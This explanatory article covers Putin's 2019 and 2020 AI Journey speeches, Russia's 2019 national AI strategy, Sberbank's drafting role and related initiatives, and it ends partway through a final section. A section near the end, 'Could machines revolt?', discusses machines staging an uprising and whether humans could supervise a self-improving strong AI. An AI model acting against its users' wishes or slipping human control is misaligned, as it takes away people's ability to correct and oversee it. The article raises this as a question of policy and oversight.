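# Vladimir Putin's speeches at the AI Journey conferences of 2019 and 2020

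## What led up to the two speeches?

Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at two AI Journey conferences, in Moscow on 9 November 2019 and by video link on 4 December 2020. In the first speech he presented a national AI strategy that he had signed a month earlier. In the second he asked for the laws, sector plans and changes in teaching needed to carry it out. The bank that hosts the conference did most of the work on the strategy.

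AI Journey is the annual AI conference of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, describes a two-day event that draws scientists, developers and business people to Moscow and has seven regional offshoots. It grew out of a 2016 contest in which, according to Moscow State University (2016), Sberbank gave entrants disguised records of customers' transactions and challenged them to work out the customers' demographics or predict their spending, for a prize fund of 900,000 rubles. The organisers billed the 2025 conference as the tenth, which puts the first in 2016. Their announcement, ARKA's *A three-day journey into the future of artificial intelligence* (2025), also lists the state's holding in Sberbank as 50% plus one voting share, which is just enough for control.

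### Why a bank drafted national policy

German Gref, a former economy minister, has headed Sberbank since 2007. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Petrella, Miller and Cooper, 2021) describes him as a confidant of Putin's. Before he arrived, Russians associated the bank with Soviet-style bureaucracy, and many credit his spending on technology with making it efficient. Its software subsidiary, SberTech, had grown to 11,500 employees by 2020. In 2017 the bank opened what was then the country's largest data centre. It also trained more than 35,000 of its staff in AI skills. In September 2020 it dropped the word "bank" from its logo and became Sber.

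That record partly explains the Kremlin's choice, but Petrella and colleagues also give political reasons. Yandex, Russia's largest technology firm, was the obvious candidate on technical grounds, but it was privately owned and had clashed openly with the Kremlin. Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, showed less interest in AI. When the government held a competition to draft plans for several digital technologies, no Rostec subsidiary applied to draft the one for AI. Petrella and colleagues also raise the possibility that some Kremlin officials wanted to keep AI investment from being limited to the military and the security services.

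Sberbank had its own interest in the work. Alongside the strategy, it drafted a "roadmap", a separate plan for funding and developing particular AI technologies. More than a fifth of the roadmap's investment budget was for the bank's own processes. Petrella and colleagues think the bank would probably have made those investments anyway.

Private firms, including Yandex, contributed to the strategy, but Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, led the drafting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) names Gref as one of the strategy's driving forces and describes a largely corporate effort in which Sberbank coordinated Yandex, Mail.ru Group (an internet company) and Gazprom Neft (an oil company).

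### From a school lesson to a presidential order

Putin made his best-known statement about AI on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl that the Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch. He told the students that AI held huge opportunities and also threats that were hard to foresee, then added, according to GantNews, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), were about choosing a career and outdoing foreign competitors, and did not mention AI.

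Some news outlets took this as a declaration that Russia meant to rule the world through AI. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) corrected that reading. Putin had gone on to say that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and had promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how as it shared its nuclear technology. Nocetti treats the sentence as hyperbole. It was not a policy, and Putin did not ask for one until sixteen months later.

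The Ministry of Defence made the first large proposal in March 2018, a ten-point plan for a national AI centre, a training system and AI war games. The plan put government bodies in the lead and included little about private firms. Two months later Putin set national development goals up to 2024, including the spread of digital technology through the economy. The government built a national programme called Digital Economy around these goals, and the AI strategy later drew on that programme for funding and administration.

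After a meeting of the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body, on 15 January 2019, Putin told the government to work out "approaches" to a national AI strategy by 25 February. Defense One's *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019) quotes the order, which named Sberbank as a participant. On 27 February he ordered the strategy itself, due by 15 June. Bendett (2019), in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*, interpreted the order as a response to worry that American and Chinese competitors were outspending Russian developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Russia was also almost the only large country without an AI strategy.

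Putin gave the fullest preview on 30 May 2019, at a meeting on AI at School 21, a training centre for programmers that the state and Sberbank had set up in Moscow. Returning to his theme of 2017, he said that if someone could secure a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world", as translated in TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019). His "rule the world" lines come from this meeting and from Yaroslavl in 2017, though writers often attribute them to his AI Journey speeches. Both times he was warning against a monopoly in someone else's hands.

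In May, Putin concluded that Russia "must ensure technological sovereignty" in AI, which he called a condition for the viability of business, the quality of life and the defence of the state. He also wanted "universal solutions" that would work in any industry, not just algorithms for narrow tasks. The rest of the speech reads like an outline of the strategy. He asked for far more research money, incentives for private investors, retraining and digital education, and named strong schools of mathematics and physics and cheap, widespread internet access as Russia's advantages. According to Interfax's *Russia should set up special regimes for AI investment*, he also called for flexible legislation, protection for patents and special regimes for private investment. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) described his attention to intellectual property and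 citizens' rights as somewhat surprising.

Sberbank's draft reached Putin that summer, and parts of it were more specific than the text he signed. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019) reports proposals that at least half of Russian schools use AI to tailor each child's education and that AI specialists earn as much as their counterparts in the ten leading countries. Researchers at the Russian Academy of Sciences objected that the draft defined AI incorrectly and was unclear about data exchange.

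### What the National AI Strategy contains

Putin approved the strategy by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree fills about a page, and the strategy follows in 59 numbered paragraphs.

The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can "simulate human cognitive functions", including learning by itself and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. On specific tasks, its results must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes infrastructure, software and procedures for handling data, so a government AI programme can pay for data centres as well as algorithms.

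The drafters distinguished two levels of AI. They classed everything built with machine learning so far as "weak" AI, which could solve only highly specialised problems. *Strong AI*, which they also called artificial general intelligence, would be able to think, interact with others, handle many kinds of problem and adapt to changing circumstances, as a person can. They described creating it as a complex problem spanning engineering, the natural and social sciences and the humanities, and cautioned that solving it might do harm as well as good. They nonetheless made it an aim of basic research. The lines of work they listed included simulating biological decision-making, such as that of a bee swarm or an ant hill.

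Seven principles bind everyone who carries out the strategy:

- protection of human rights, including the right to work;
- security, which rules out using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally;
- transparency about how an AI system reaches its results;
- technological sovereignty;
- close ties between research and the working economy;
- thrift, in the sense of using existing policy measures first;
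- support for competition between Russian organisations.

*Technological sovereignty* means a "necessary level" of national self-sufficiency in AI, which Russia is to reach partly by using mostly domestic technology. Nocetti places the idea among the drives for "import substitution", the replacement of foreign goods with Russian ones, that followed the sanctions over the annexation of Crimea. One reason given in the strategy is that the few companies that lead the world market are raising barriers against newcomers. The self-sufficiency it calls for is only partial, since it also provides for recruiting foreign scientists, joining international open-source projects and cooperating on technical standards. Nocetti thinks Russia, much like the European Union, was trying to profit from technological interdependence while protecting its home market.

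The targets fall into six areas, with dates of 2024 and 2030.

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more articles, citations, registered inventions and applied solutions | No separate target |
| Software | Russian open-source AI libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market |
| Data | Datasets in a common format, open to Russian organisations on public platforms | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
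| Hardware | Russian microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as foreign ones; high-performance data centres | Those processors in wide use at home and abroad; data centres built on them |
| Talent | Many more people with AI skills; attractive pay and conditions | World-class degree programmes; no shortage of specialists |
| Law | The legal conditions that the strategy requires | A flexible system of rules that protects public safety and encourages AI |

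Few of the strategy's goals have numerical targets. The drafters left indicators and target values to a later action plan. The decree does not contain the figures that Petrella and colleagues attribute to the strategy, a planned rise in Russia's share of the world AI market from 0.2% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2024. In October 2019, CSET's analysts criticised the strategy's vague metrics and lack of a budget. They also noted that it does not discuss military uses of AI, although national security is among its stated goals and the armed forces were pursuing robotics and unmanned systems.

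The measures are more concrete than the targets. The drafters wanted common methods for collecting and labelling data, and public platforms to hold medical, weather and industrial data, recordings of speech and other sound, and video surveillance footage. The data would stay mainly in Russia, and Russian public authorities and organisations would have priority access. CSET's analysts contrasted this with an American executive order of the same year, under which government agencies were to open their data to private developers.

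The hardware measures consist of state support for Russian processors and electronic components, research into new types of computer, and data centres that give developers and scientists computing power on preferential terms. This was probably the hardest part of the plan. Petrella and colleagues described Russia's electronics industry as small and working mostly for the military, and they expected the country to keep running its AI on equipment from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

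The plan was to teach programming, data analysis and machine learning at every level of education and to add competitions for gifted pupils. Competitive salaries and simpler rules on work permits and citizenship were meant to attract foreigners and bring back Russians who had left. Russian developers earned about a quarter as much as their American counterparts.

The legal part starts from the premise that too much regulation would slow the technology down. Public bodies could let AI systems make some decisions by themselves, except where a decision might infringe someone's rights or the task concerned public or national safety. Developers would get simpler testing procedures and easier access to data, partly through an *experimental legal regime*.

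Such a regime, often called a regulatory sandbox, temporarily exempts a new technology from ordinary rules so that it can be tried in a set place or sector. Traffic law, for example, assumes that a person is driving, so a company that sends an empty car down a city street breaks the law. Under a special regime, the authorities can permit the trial on certain streets for a limited time, then use the results to decide whether to change the law for everyone. Russia had been testing driverless cars on roads in Moscow and the republic of Tatarstan since 2019, the Carnegie Endowment reports, and in March 2020 extended the experiment to eleven more regions.

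The strategy mentions the experimental regime in connection with data, mainly anonymised data from public authorities and medical organisations. In *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, Gaaze (2019) described a plan from that August for Sberbank and the city of Moscow to analyse anonymised data on payments, fines and health screenings within a special legal framework. He feared that the bank would use the results to steer its customers and the Kremlin to steer voters, and he wanted a public debate before either got access. His account of their motives is conjecture, but the strategy does not provide for such a debate.

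The decree also gave the government three orders. The first was to amend the Digital Economy programme and approve a federal AI project, the funded plan for carrying out the strategy, by 15 December 2019. The government missed that deadline by months. It was also to report to the president on progress every year and set aside money in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy was to come up for amendment every three years, and Putin signed a long set of changes in February 2024, TASS reported. Business and science were to form an association to coordinate their side of the work. In the week of the 2019 conference, Gref announced one led by Sberbank and its partners in drafting the strategy.

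## What did Putin say at the 2019 conference?

AI Journey took place at the Expocentre Fairgrounds in Moscow on 8 and 9 November 2019. The Roscongress Foundation, which helped organise it, reported more than 5,000 attendees from 20 countries in an account published by Invest in Regions. American and Chinese companies exhibited alongside Russian ones. Belgorod State University, which had two students there, lists Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Huawei among the exhibitors that Putin and senior ministers visited.

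Putin addressed the plenary session on Saturday, the second day of the conference. Most of the English wording of the speech comes from three state-owned outlets, TASS, RT and Sputnik.

### His case for AI

Putin's main claim was that Russia should and could become "one of the global leaders" in AI, which he called, in TASS's translation, "a question of our future, of Russia's place in the world". The aim of being one leader among several fits his earlier warnings against a monopoly. As evidence, he cited the quality of Russian education in mathematics, physics and other sciences, and in the humanities. On the front page of its website, President of Russia (2019), the Kremlin quoted a related sentence in which he described people, "their talent and energy", as the key to success in AI and every other field of technology. But a leading country needs more than good schools, and Russia was behind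 on the domestic processors and competitive salaries that the strategy also called for.

He also warned that if the country rejected change, its capacity, "no matter how powerful it is today", could quickly become outdated and "could even equal zero". Zero is an exaggeration, but the point is reasonable, since a country that stands still grows weaker relative to rivals that improve.

Putin then listed areas that he said depended "largely" on Russia's success in AI, "both now and in the near future": safe and comfortable cities, health care, education, logistics and transport, the exploration of space and the oceans, and finally defence. This was an overstatement for 2019, when, according to the strategy itself, AI could solve only highly specialised problems. The strategy does not discuss military uses, but by including defence Putin briefly acknowledged that the armed forces had a stake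 in the technology. The reports of the speech mention no military programme or target.

Putin also expected AI to remove the "inertia and clumsiness of the bureaucratic machine" and make administrative procedures far more efficient and transparent. People would then see what the authorities were doing, how they did it and what guided their decisions, which he considered extremely important for social stability.

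The promise of efficiency is easier to believe than the promise of openness. RT's *Rage against the (bureaucratic) machine* observed that Russian red tape had already eased somewhat as more dealings with the state moved onto computers, and AI could reduce it further. But citizens learn how officials decide only if the officials disclose their reasons, and a system that sorts applications by a method nobody can explain could make those reasons harder to find. The strategy's transparency principle covers how an AI system reaches its results but does not require a ministry to explain why it adopted the system or how it uses them.

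Sputnik's *Putin Explains How AI Research Can Help Bring About New Civilisational Breakthroughs* (2019) reports that Putin compared progress in AI research to the Age of Discovery and to spaceflight. He said that history had few examples of such different branches of knowledge coming together, and called the work "a step into the unknown". He said this was especially true of *strong AI*, meaning broad, human-level AI, which might become "a foundation and a breakthrough for the entire civilisation".

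Putin used the phrase "a step into the unknown" more to recruit than to warn. He went on to recommend this "attractive challenge" to young people who were "not afraid to dream and to work hard". The wording of the strategy had been more guarded.

### What he asked for

Putin thanked the people who had worked on the strategy and called for fast progress. He wanted the state, professionals in the field and business to work together to turn plans into products that could compete and sell. He placed the main responsibility on government agencies, state corporations and companies with state shareholdings, and named the criterion he would judge them by.

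The translations of that criterion differ. In TASS's version, the most important measure is how far these bodies strengthen "the country's technological solvency". Invest in Regions has "the technological viability of the nation". The Russian word was probably *sostoyatelnost*, which can mean either a debtor's ability to pay or the soundness of a plan. A translator would be unlikely to render *suverenitet* (sovereignty), the strategy's principle, as "solvency" or "viability".

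Putin's criterion in November was viability, which was looser than the sovereignty he had insisted on in May because a company could meet it with foreign parts. The two overlap, since a country that cannot produce working technology has to buy it from someone else. But a state company that equipped its data centre with the best American processors would become more capable and also more dependent on the United States.

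His second request was for more specialists and better teaching. TASS quotes him as wanting to "greatly expand the amount and quality of training" for programmers, mathematicians, computational linguists and people who process data. He also wanted Russian universities to become leaders in AI. According to EWDN, a news service on Russian technology and investment, he said that people in every profession should have to know how to work with AI, including teachers, doctors, the police and civil servants at all levels. The reports give no figure for new university places and no date.

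Putin wanted developers to have wider access to data and the state to remove "unnecessary hurdles", without eroding people's rights or interests. In the passages that RT carried, he did not say how to tell an unnecessary hurdle from a necessary protection. RT's editors seem to have been unsure how much weight to give the protections. Their first headline had Putin saying that AI "has to be regulated". About five hours later they replaced it with one about red tape and changed the text to refer to "some safeguards".

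Putin's best-known request concerned ethics. He said that AI was having a growing effect on the labour market and daily life, and that people were already debating its social consequences. TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence* quotes his mild suggestion that the profession and companies "should contemplate drawing up" moral rules for dealings between humans and AI. As starting points, he offered the principles that human beings are "the highest value" and that nobody should invent technology for its own sake. According to RT's report, he said that the state would work on that basis and that he hoped the profession would too.

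Putin's suggestion, as reported, left developers to write the rules for their own conduct. There is a practical case for this, since developers know best where their systems fail and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, but they also have an interest in lenient rules. The reported suggestion gave no role in the drafting to the patients, borrowers or employees about whom AI systems would make decisions. It also included no deadline or penalty, though a code of ethics did follow later.

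The effect on jobs had come up that same day in a panel on "social AI", which opened the second day of the conference. The speakers, who included the economy minister, Maxim Oreshkin, named job losses and critical errors as the main public fears. They did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment in Russia in the coming years, but they advised people in every profession to keep teaching themselves new skills.

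None of Putin's requests, as the agencies reported them, was a binding order. The October decree contained the binding orders, which covered the federal AI project, yearly reports and budget money. In the speech, Putin added no deadline to these orders and made no official responsible for training, data access or ethics. His criterion for state companies may still have influenced their managers, who knew that the president could affect their careers.

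### An alliance and a supercomputer

Gref had already announced a joint effort by business on the first day. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* names the six founders of what became the AI-Russia Alliance:

- Sberbank;
- Yandex;
- Mail.ru Group;
- MTS, a mobile phone operator;
- Gazprom Neft;
- the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign wealth fund.

The Alliance's founders, none of them a defence company, signed the agreement during the conference. Four of them had worked together on the strategy, so the Alliance largely continued an existing partnership. Henni (2019) remarked in *November Report* that Yandex and Mail.ru had put aside their rivalry to join.

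The members said they aimed for a leading position on world markets. TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance* adds more specific plans to make AI easier to introduce, work together on rules for driverless transport and perhaps halve the time it takes to develop a new oil field. Gazprom Neft credited a "cognitive system" for oil prospecting with extra production from a field in Yamal, in the Arctic. It planned to use the system next around Noyabrsk, where it estimated the potential at 3 million barrels.

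EWDN, drawing on the business daily *Vedomosti*, reported that the Alliance would not be a legal entity, though its members could set up companies, funds or public-private partnerships for particular projects. Firms of any size could join. The Ministry of Economic Development was in charge on the government side, and Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov was to coordinate. The founders still had to agree on an action plan and divide up the work.

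The members did not intend to ask for money from the state budget. They would use their own resources and look for private investors, and RDIF said it had already attracted at least $2 billion to Russian AI companies. However, the state controlled Sberbank, RDIF and, through Gazprom, its subsidiary Gazprom Neft, so the distinction between state and private money was not sharp. MTS could also contribute anonymised data from its 78 million customers. The members planned to write common principles for using data and take part in drafting regulations, so they would help decide how wide the access that Putin had called for should be.

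On the first day, Sberbank unveiled a supercomputer called Christofari, named after Nikolai Christofari, the first customer of the savings bank from which Sberbank descends. Sberbank reported a speed of 6.7 petaflops, or 6.7 quadrillion calculations a second, on LINPACK, a standard test in which a machine solves large systems of linear equations. That made it the fastest computer in Russia and, according to EWDN's *Sberbank and SberCloud launch Russia’s fastest supercomputer*, 29th in the TOP500 world ranking.

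bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) reported that the bank was already running speech recognition and automated customer service on the machine. The bank did not disclose the machine's cost. From 12 December, other companies, scientists and government bodies could rent time on it through SberCloud, the bank's cloud service. A small firm could therefore train a large model without buying hardware, one of the strategy's aims.

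Christofari did not advance the strategy's other hardware aim, which was to develop Russian processors as good as foreign ones. Sberbank had built it with the American company Nvidia, using Nvidia's DGX-2 machines and V100 chips. It illustrates the difference between viability and sovereignty, because Russian developers gained computing power they had lacked, but it came from an American supplier. Sberbank also used Nvidia chips for Christofari's faster successor, Christofari Neo, and Data Center Dynamics' *Sberbank launches the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, Christofari Neo* notes that a Yandex machine soon overtook Neo.

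### The school examination contest

The organisers also announced the winners of an online contest to write a program that could pass a school-leaving examination. About 350 people from 14 countries competed in 98 teams for a prize fund of 3 million rubles, of which the winners received 1 million. Invest in Regions presents the contest as a step towards artificial general intelligence, which Putin described as a step into the unknown.

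Shavrina, Emelyanov and colleagues (2020), who organised the competition and many of whom worked for Sberbank, describe it in *Humans Keep It One Hundred*. The test was the Russian-language paper of the Unified State Exam, which has 26 short tasks on spelling, grammar, punctuation, style and meaning, followed by an essay of at least 150 words about a passage of prose. Entrants could have had the answers to published exam papers, so experts at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, wrote 60 new ones. The organisers used half for a public leaderboard and half for the final ranking. Each program ran without internet access and had 30 minutes to return its answers. Software marked the short tasks, and three experts independently marked each essay. Any essay that fell below 60% on an originality check scored zero.

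The teams sent in 2,355 solutions. They started from a sample program by the organisers that scored 30 points out of 100, above the 24 needed for a school certificate but below the 36 needed to apply to a university. It wrote essays crudely, by identifying the theme, choosing a ready-made opening, pasting important sentences from the passage into templates and having a language model trained on school essays continue from there.

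Belgorod State University gives the top mark as 63 and reports that almost none of the programs could handle the essay. Shavrina and colleagues report an average human score of 68 and a score of 69 for a system that combined the best-performing models. The claim that AI had matched the average pupil is based on the score of 69.

That was a respectable result for 2019, but weak evidence of general intelligence. The sample program identified the type of task and then called a separate script for it. The best teams also used different methods for different tasks, with dictionaries of word stress for one, hand-written grammar rules for another, and BERT, a language model from Google, for several. One entry that used BERT made no mistakes in the final round on a task about whether to write words together or separately. By the strategy's definitions, such a program was a collection of weak AI systems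 that together could take an exam in one subject.

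## What did Putin say and order at the 2020 conference?

The pandemic moved AI Journey online in 2020. On 4 December Gref hosted the main discussion, on AI as the "prime technology" of the century. Putin joined by video link from Novo-Ogaryovo, his residence outside Moscow. More than 28,000 people from 90 countries had registered, according to the Kazakh president's office in *Kazakhstan President participated in the International Conference "Artificial Intelligence Journey"* (2020). About 5,000 had attended the year before, though registering online takes less effort than travelling to Moscow.

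Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also took part, and Putin welcomed him as the leader of one of Russia's closest allies. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from the American non-profit research organisation CNA, reprints most of what Putin said in the Kremlin's English translation. His remarks are more practical than his 2019 speech, and this time he set deadlines for some of his requests.

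### Why he wanted Russia to move faster

Putin began his case with the pandemic. He said that a year earlier, many people had thought certain AI projects belonged to a distant or "nearly fantastic" future. When the coronavirus overloaded the health service in the spring, algorithms helped doctors diagnose the disease and analyse test results quickly. He expected 10% of the country's medical institutions to use such technology in 2021.

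Moscow was already using AI for diagnosis on a large scale. CNA cites its mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, who said in late November that AI had processed more than 500,000 CT scans there to help diagnose COVID-19 and estimate the damage to each patient's lungs. The scans were part of a wider trial of medical AI that began at the end of 2019 and involved 21 companies. The figure is good evidence that doctors had the software, but it doesn't show how often the software was right. Moscow was also far from typical, since Putin's target would leave nine in ten of Russia's medical institutions without AI diagnosis.

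Putin thought that in those months Russia and the world had made progress that might otherwise have taken years or decades. One of his examples was the switch to online lessons, which he called "a blessing in disguise". Teaching by video call is not a use of AI, but Putin tended to count the adoption of any digital tool during the pandemic as progress towards AI.

Putin's main aim was a *digital transformation* of the whole country in the coming decade. Public services and entire industries would move onto digital systems, and AI and the analysis of large datasets would be introduced "everywhere". The state would provide most public services automatically, before anyone applied for them. When a child was born, for instance, algorithms would issue the certificates and the papers for "maternity capital", a state payment to families with children.

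Putin said that Russia must rely on "sovereign technological achievements" in this work, and he named domestic start-ups and the country's schools of mathematics as their source. This wording was closer to the strategy's than his 2019 criterion of technological "viability" had been. However, none of the orders in the reprinted speech concerned processors, the part of the technology for which Russia depended most on other countries. Sber also worked with foreign partners. Three days after the speech, it and Microsoft announced an AI system for controlling robots that they had developed together.

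To show that Russia could manage the task, Putin listed driverless cars being tested in several cities, ships that could sail inland waters without a crew, and self-steering combine harvesters on trial in 15 regions. He also said that Russia was building unmanned vessels, including submarines, for defence. This was a more specific reference to military uses than he had made in 2019. He said that Yandex was among the world's top five companies in AI research, "if I am not mistaken", and that Moscow ranked second among the world's large cities for AI education and research. He did not say who had compiled either ranking. But Russian specialists quoted in the press coverage that CNA summarises saw the United States and China as far ahead, and some thought that Russia did relatively little AI research.

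Putin ended by warning that AI was not a fashion that would disappear "tomorrow or the day after". He said history had many cases of large corporations and even countries that "literally slept through" a technological breakthrough and were "swept off the historical stage overnight", but he declined to name any. Companies do sometimes collapse this quickly, but a country that misses a technology usually declines over decades.

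TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype* reports that Putin addressed the warning to colleagues in ministries, regions, state companies, research centres and universities, asking them "to hear me now". He told them they faced a difficult test of their ability to give up worn-out ideas. He compared the task with the building of Russia's railways around 1900 and the electrification of the 1920s and 1930s, then claimed that such far-reaching plans had "never existed anywhere". That claim is hard to accept, since most other large countries had adopted AI strategies before Russia did.

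### The orders

Putin numbered some of his requests and scattered others through the speech. The main ones were as follows.

| Request | Who was to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft laws on experimental legal regimes for AI in particular sectors | The government, which was to submit them to parliament | None, but "quickly" |
| A digital transformation strategy for ten key sectors, with practical measures to introduce AI | The government | "Very soon" |
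| AI and digital transformation programmes for regions and industries | Regional and industry authorities | None |
| A draft law giving developers access to big data, including the state's | Not named | First quarter of 2021 |
| Incentives for private investment in Russian AI and software | The government, which was already working on them | None |
| New content and teaching methods for university mathematics, computer science, big data and information security | Universities | Start of the next academic year |
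| AI and big data modules in degree courses for all professions | Universities | From the next academic year |
| Better teaching of mathematics and computer science in schools | The government | None |

Putin phrased most of these as requests. He said he "would like to ask" the government for the laws on experimental regimes, and he used the word "instruct" only about schools. A president's request differs from an instruction mainly in courtesy. Xinhua (2020), the Chinese state news agency, reported the first request as an instruction. A formal list of presidential instructions followed the conference, and CNA (2021) covered the list in a newsletter.

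The experimental regimes, with their temporary exemptions from ordinary rules, came first because the law had not kept up with the technology. Putin said that many systems in use in Moscow were "significantly ahead" of national regulation. He admitted that Russia had little experience of enforcing rules on such technology and that the issues were sensitive, so the country should move "carefully and gradually". Elsewhere in the speech he wanted everyone to move "faster and more resolutely". Experimental regimes are a reasonable way to reconcile speed with caution, because a failure in one sector or city does limited damage. But he did not say which sectors should come first or who would decide that an experiment had failed.

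He also described plans to extend the exemptions to a whole district in the Imereti Valley, on the Black Sea coast. An AI research centre was forming there around Sirius, a centre for gifted young people. The district was to become a "federal territory" under new provisions of the constitution, with special rules for inventing new technology. Sber was ready to start projects there.

Putin wanted AI to assist doctors and to spread through city services, utilities, transport and industry, though the reprinted text does not list all ten sectors. The results were to show in "the quality of people's lives", and the government was to monitor them constantly and remove existing and future obstacles. Without a measure for each sector, a ministry could report almost any new software as a success.

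Putin's request for a data law had the firmest deadline. Neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, learn from large collections of examples, and Putin called big data a "growing medium" for the technology. He wanted developers to have "competitive access" to data, which probably means access on terms that let rival firms compete. Small companies stood to gain most, since a large firm like MTS already had its own customers' data. In the Kremlin's translation, the deadline was only for submitting a draft to the government, in the first quarter of 2021. The government and parliament would still have to consider it.

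Putin required the law to "rule out the risk of personal data leaks" and protect all citizens' rights. No law can rule out that risk entirely, because every additional organisation that holds a dataset is another place from which someone can steal it. Removing names does not always help, because a person's age, address and illnesses together may be enough to identify them. At the same conference, Tokayev was more realistic, pointing out that most of the information AI systems process is private and suggesting looking for a middle ground. Putin did not say how much of either access or privacy he would give up for the other.

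The requests about teaching were the most detailed. Universities were to revise the subjects AI depends on by the start of the next academic year, nine months away. From the same date, future doctors, teachers, agronomists, lawyers, managers and workers in industry and transport were to begin studying AI and data analysis. Putin had said in 2019 that people in every profession should know how to work with AI, and he now set a date for starting to teach it.

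Nine months was a short time to find enough lecturers. The federal AI project, which the government approved in final form that month, provided for further training in AI-related subjects for at least 3,360 teachers over four years. A university could meet the deadline with a short online course, but it would have struggled to offer every future doctor a course on medical AI taught by someone who knew both medicine and AI.

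Putin thought that a basic level of mathematics was no longer enough for school pupils, and he complained that computing lessons still covered programming languages and software from the previous century. He wanted pupils to learn how to launch start-ups, work in teams and make decisions independently. He even said that leadership in AI required leadership in preschool education. The government was to involve Sirius, leading universities, international mathematics centres and the specialist physics and mathematics schools that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. Those schools were among the country's strengths, but they are selective, so experience with their pupils may be a poor guide to teaching everyone else.

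According to CNA's summary of the speech, Russia would also create six research centres for AI and digital technology, raise the number of subsidised university places in AI and try to attract talent from abroad. None of this is in the newsletter's reprint of the speech, from which the editors cut two passages. The number of centres does fit government policy, because the federal AI project provided for supporting at least six AI research centres a year from 2021. Skoltech (2023), a technology university in Moscow, later listed itself among six centres created on the government's instruction.

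### Tax cuts and investment

Putin described tax cuts that the government had already decided on. From 2021, technology companies would pay insurance premiums, the social contributions employers owe on wages, at 7.6% instead of 14%. The tax on profit, which the Kremlin's translators called a "revenue tax", would fall from 20% to 3%, a cut he called revolutionary.

The lower premiums reduce the contributions on a wage bill of 1 million rubles from 140,000 rubles to 76,000. The lower profit tax reduces the tax on a profit of 1 million rubles from 200,000 rubles to 30,000. A young AI company that has yet to make a profit gains nothing from the lower profit tax, but it saves on the premiums for its programmers. The lower premiums were to last indefinitely, which also matters to a firm deciding whether to hire.

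The cuts were for the whole technology industry, so a company that wrote accounting software would benefit as much as one that developed AI. Putin mentioned them together with the goal of quadrupling investment in Russian software over the coming decade, which requires growth of about 15% a year. He gave no starting figure in rubles and did not say how much of the money should come from the state. The goal also covered all software, so Russia could reach it without investing much in AI.

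### Could machines revolt?

Early in the discussion, Putin discussed whether machines could "stage an uprising". He accepted that powerful AI would mean machines that teach themselves, and that this brought dangers. He said that AI, like the internet, must follow the laws and the moral standards that humanity had developed "over millennia". He also compared AI to nuclear energy, saying that the outcome in both cases depended on how carefully people used the technology, so they should think about the risks in advance and find ways to neutralise them.

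TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks* reports him as saying that how "actively" people use AI's opportunities depends on them. Transcript extracts in the Russian magazine ССТ's *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("People must control machines", 2022) show that the word he used was *akkuratno*, "carefully". This small error removes the caution from the sentence.

The comparison with nuclear energy fits the risk of misuse. A government can use the same physics for a power station or a bomb, and the same image-recognition software to find tumours or pick targets. The comparison does not address the question about an uprising, which concerns what a machine might do against its users' wishes. A reactor can fail, but it does not pursue aims or learn, whereas Putin had just said that powerful AI would be self-learning.

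Nuclear safety depends on more than each user's care. Governments license reactors, inspectors visit them, and treaties restrict who may have the material for weapons. If Putin had followed his comparison through, he might have proposed something similar for AI. Tokayev came closer to doing so. He warned that states could use AI as a weapon, and that countries or even corporations with the most advanced technology might dictate terms to everyone else. He suggested a memorandum between states in which political leaders would renounce the use of AI to harm people or violate their rights. It would have been a moral pact without inspectors.

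Putin said that AI would "never replace humans". Machines would "control people to a large extent", as many modern devices already did, but in the end people must control the machines. The claim about machines controlling people sounds more alarming in English than in Russian, because the verb he used in both cases, *kontrolirovat*, can mean to check or supervise as well as to command. The comparison with ordinary devices suits the milder sense, since a speed camera, for example, supervises drivers without giving them orders. He later used stronger wording, saying that people must learn to manage AI and *podchinit sebe*, "subordinate to themselves", one of the greatest technologies ever created. The Kremlin's translators rendered the Russian phrase as "master".

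To do this, he said, people had to be "bold, competent and forward-looking". In the reprinted remarks he did not say which decisions a human must always make, who would check that a system was safe before its release, or who could order its owner to switch it off. According to CNA's summary, he also stressed the importance of a moral and ethical code, a subject he had raised in 2019.

In Putin's example of a newborn child, an algorithm could wrongly decide that the family does not qualify for maternity capital. The parents would then need an official who can see the reason and has the authority to reverse the decision. Without such an official, an automatic service would be quick and convenient for most families but very hard on the few it wrongly refused. Putin asked for the service to be user-friendly and to keep personal data safe, but he did not mention appeals.

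The problem is harder with *strong AI*. Putin went beyond the strategy's definition and described a machine that would "solve any issues better than a human" and constantly improve itself. He urged scientists to pursue it boldly, even where they were unsure how to proceed. It is unclear how people would supervise a machine that was better than them at everything, including supervision, or why it would never replace them, at least in their jobs. Putin said that strong AI was worth pursuing and that people would stay in charge, but he did not explain how they would stay in charge once scientists had built it.

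### Jobs, and the president's own

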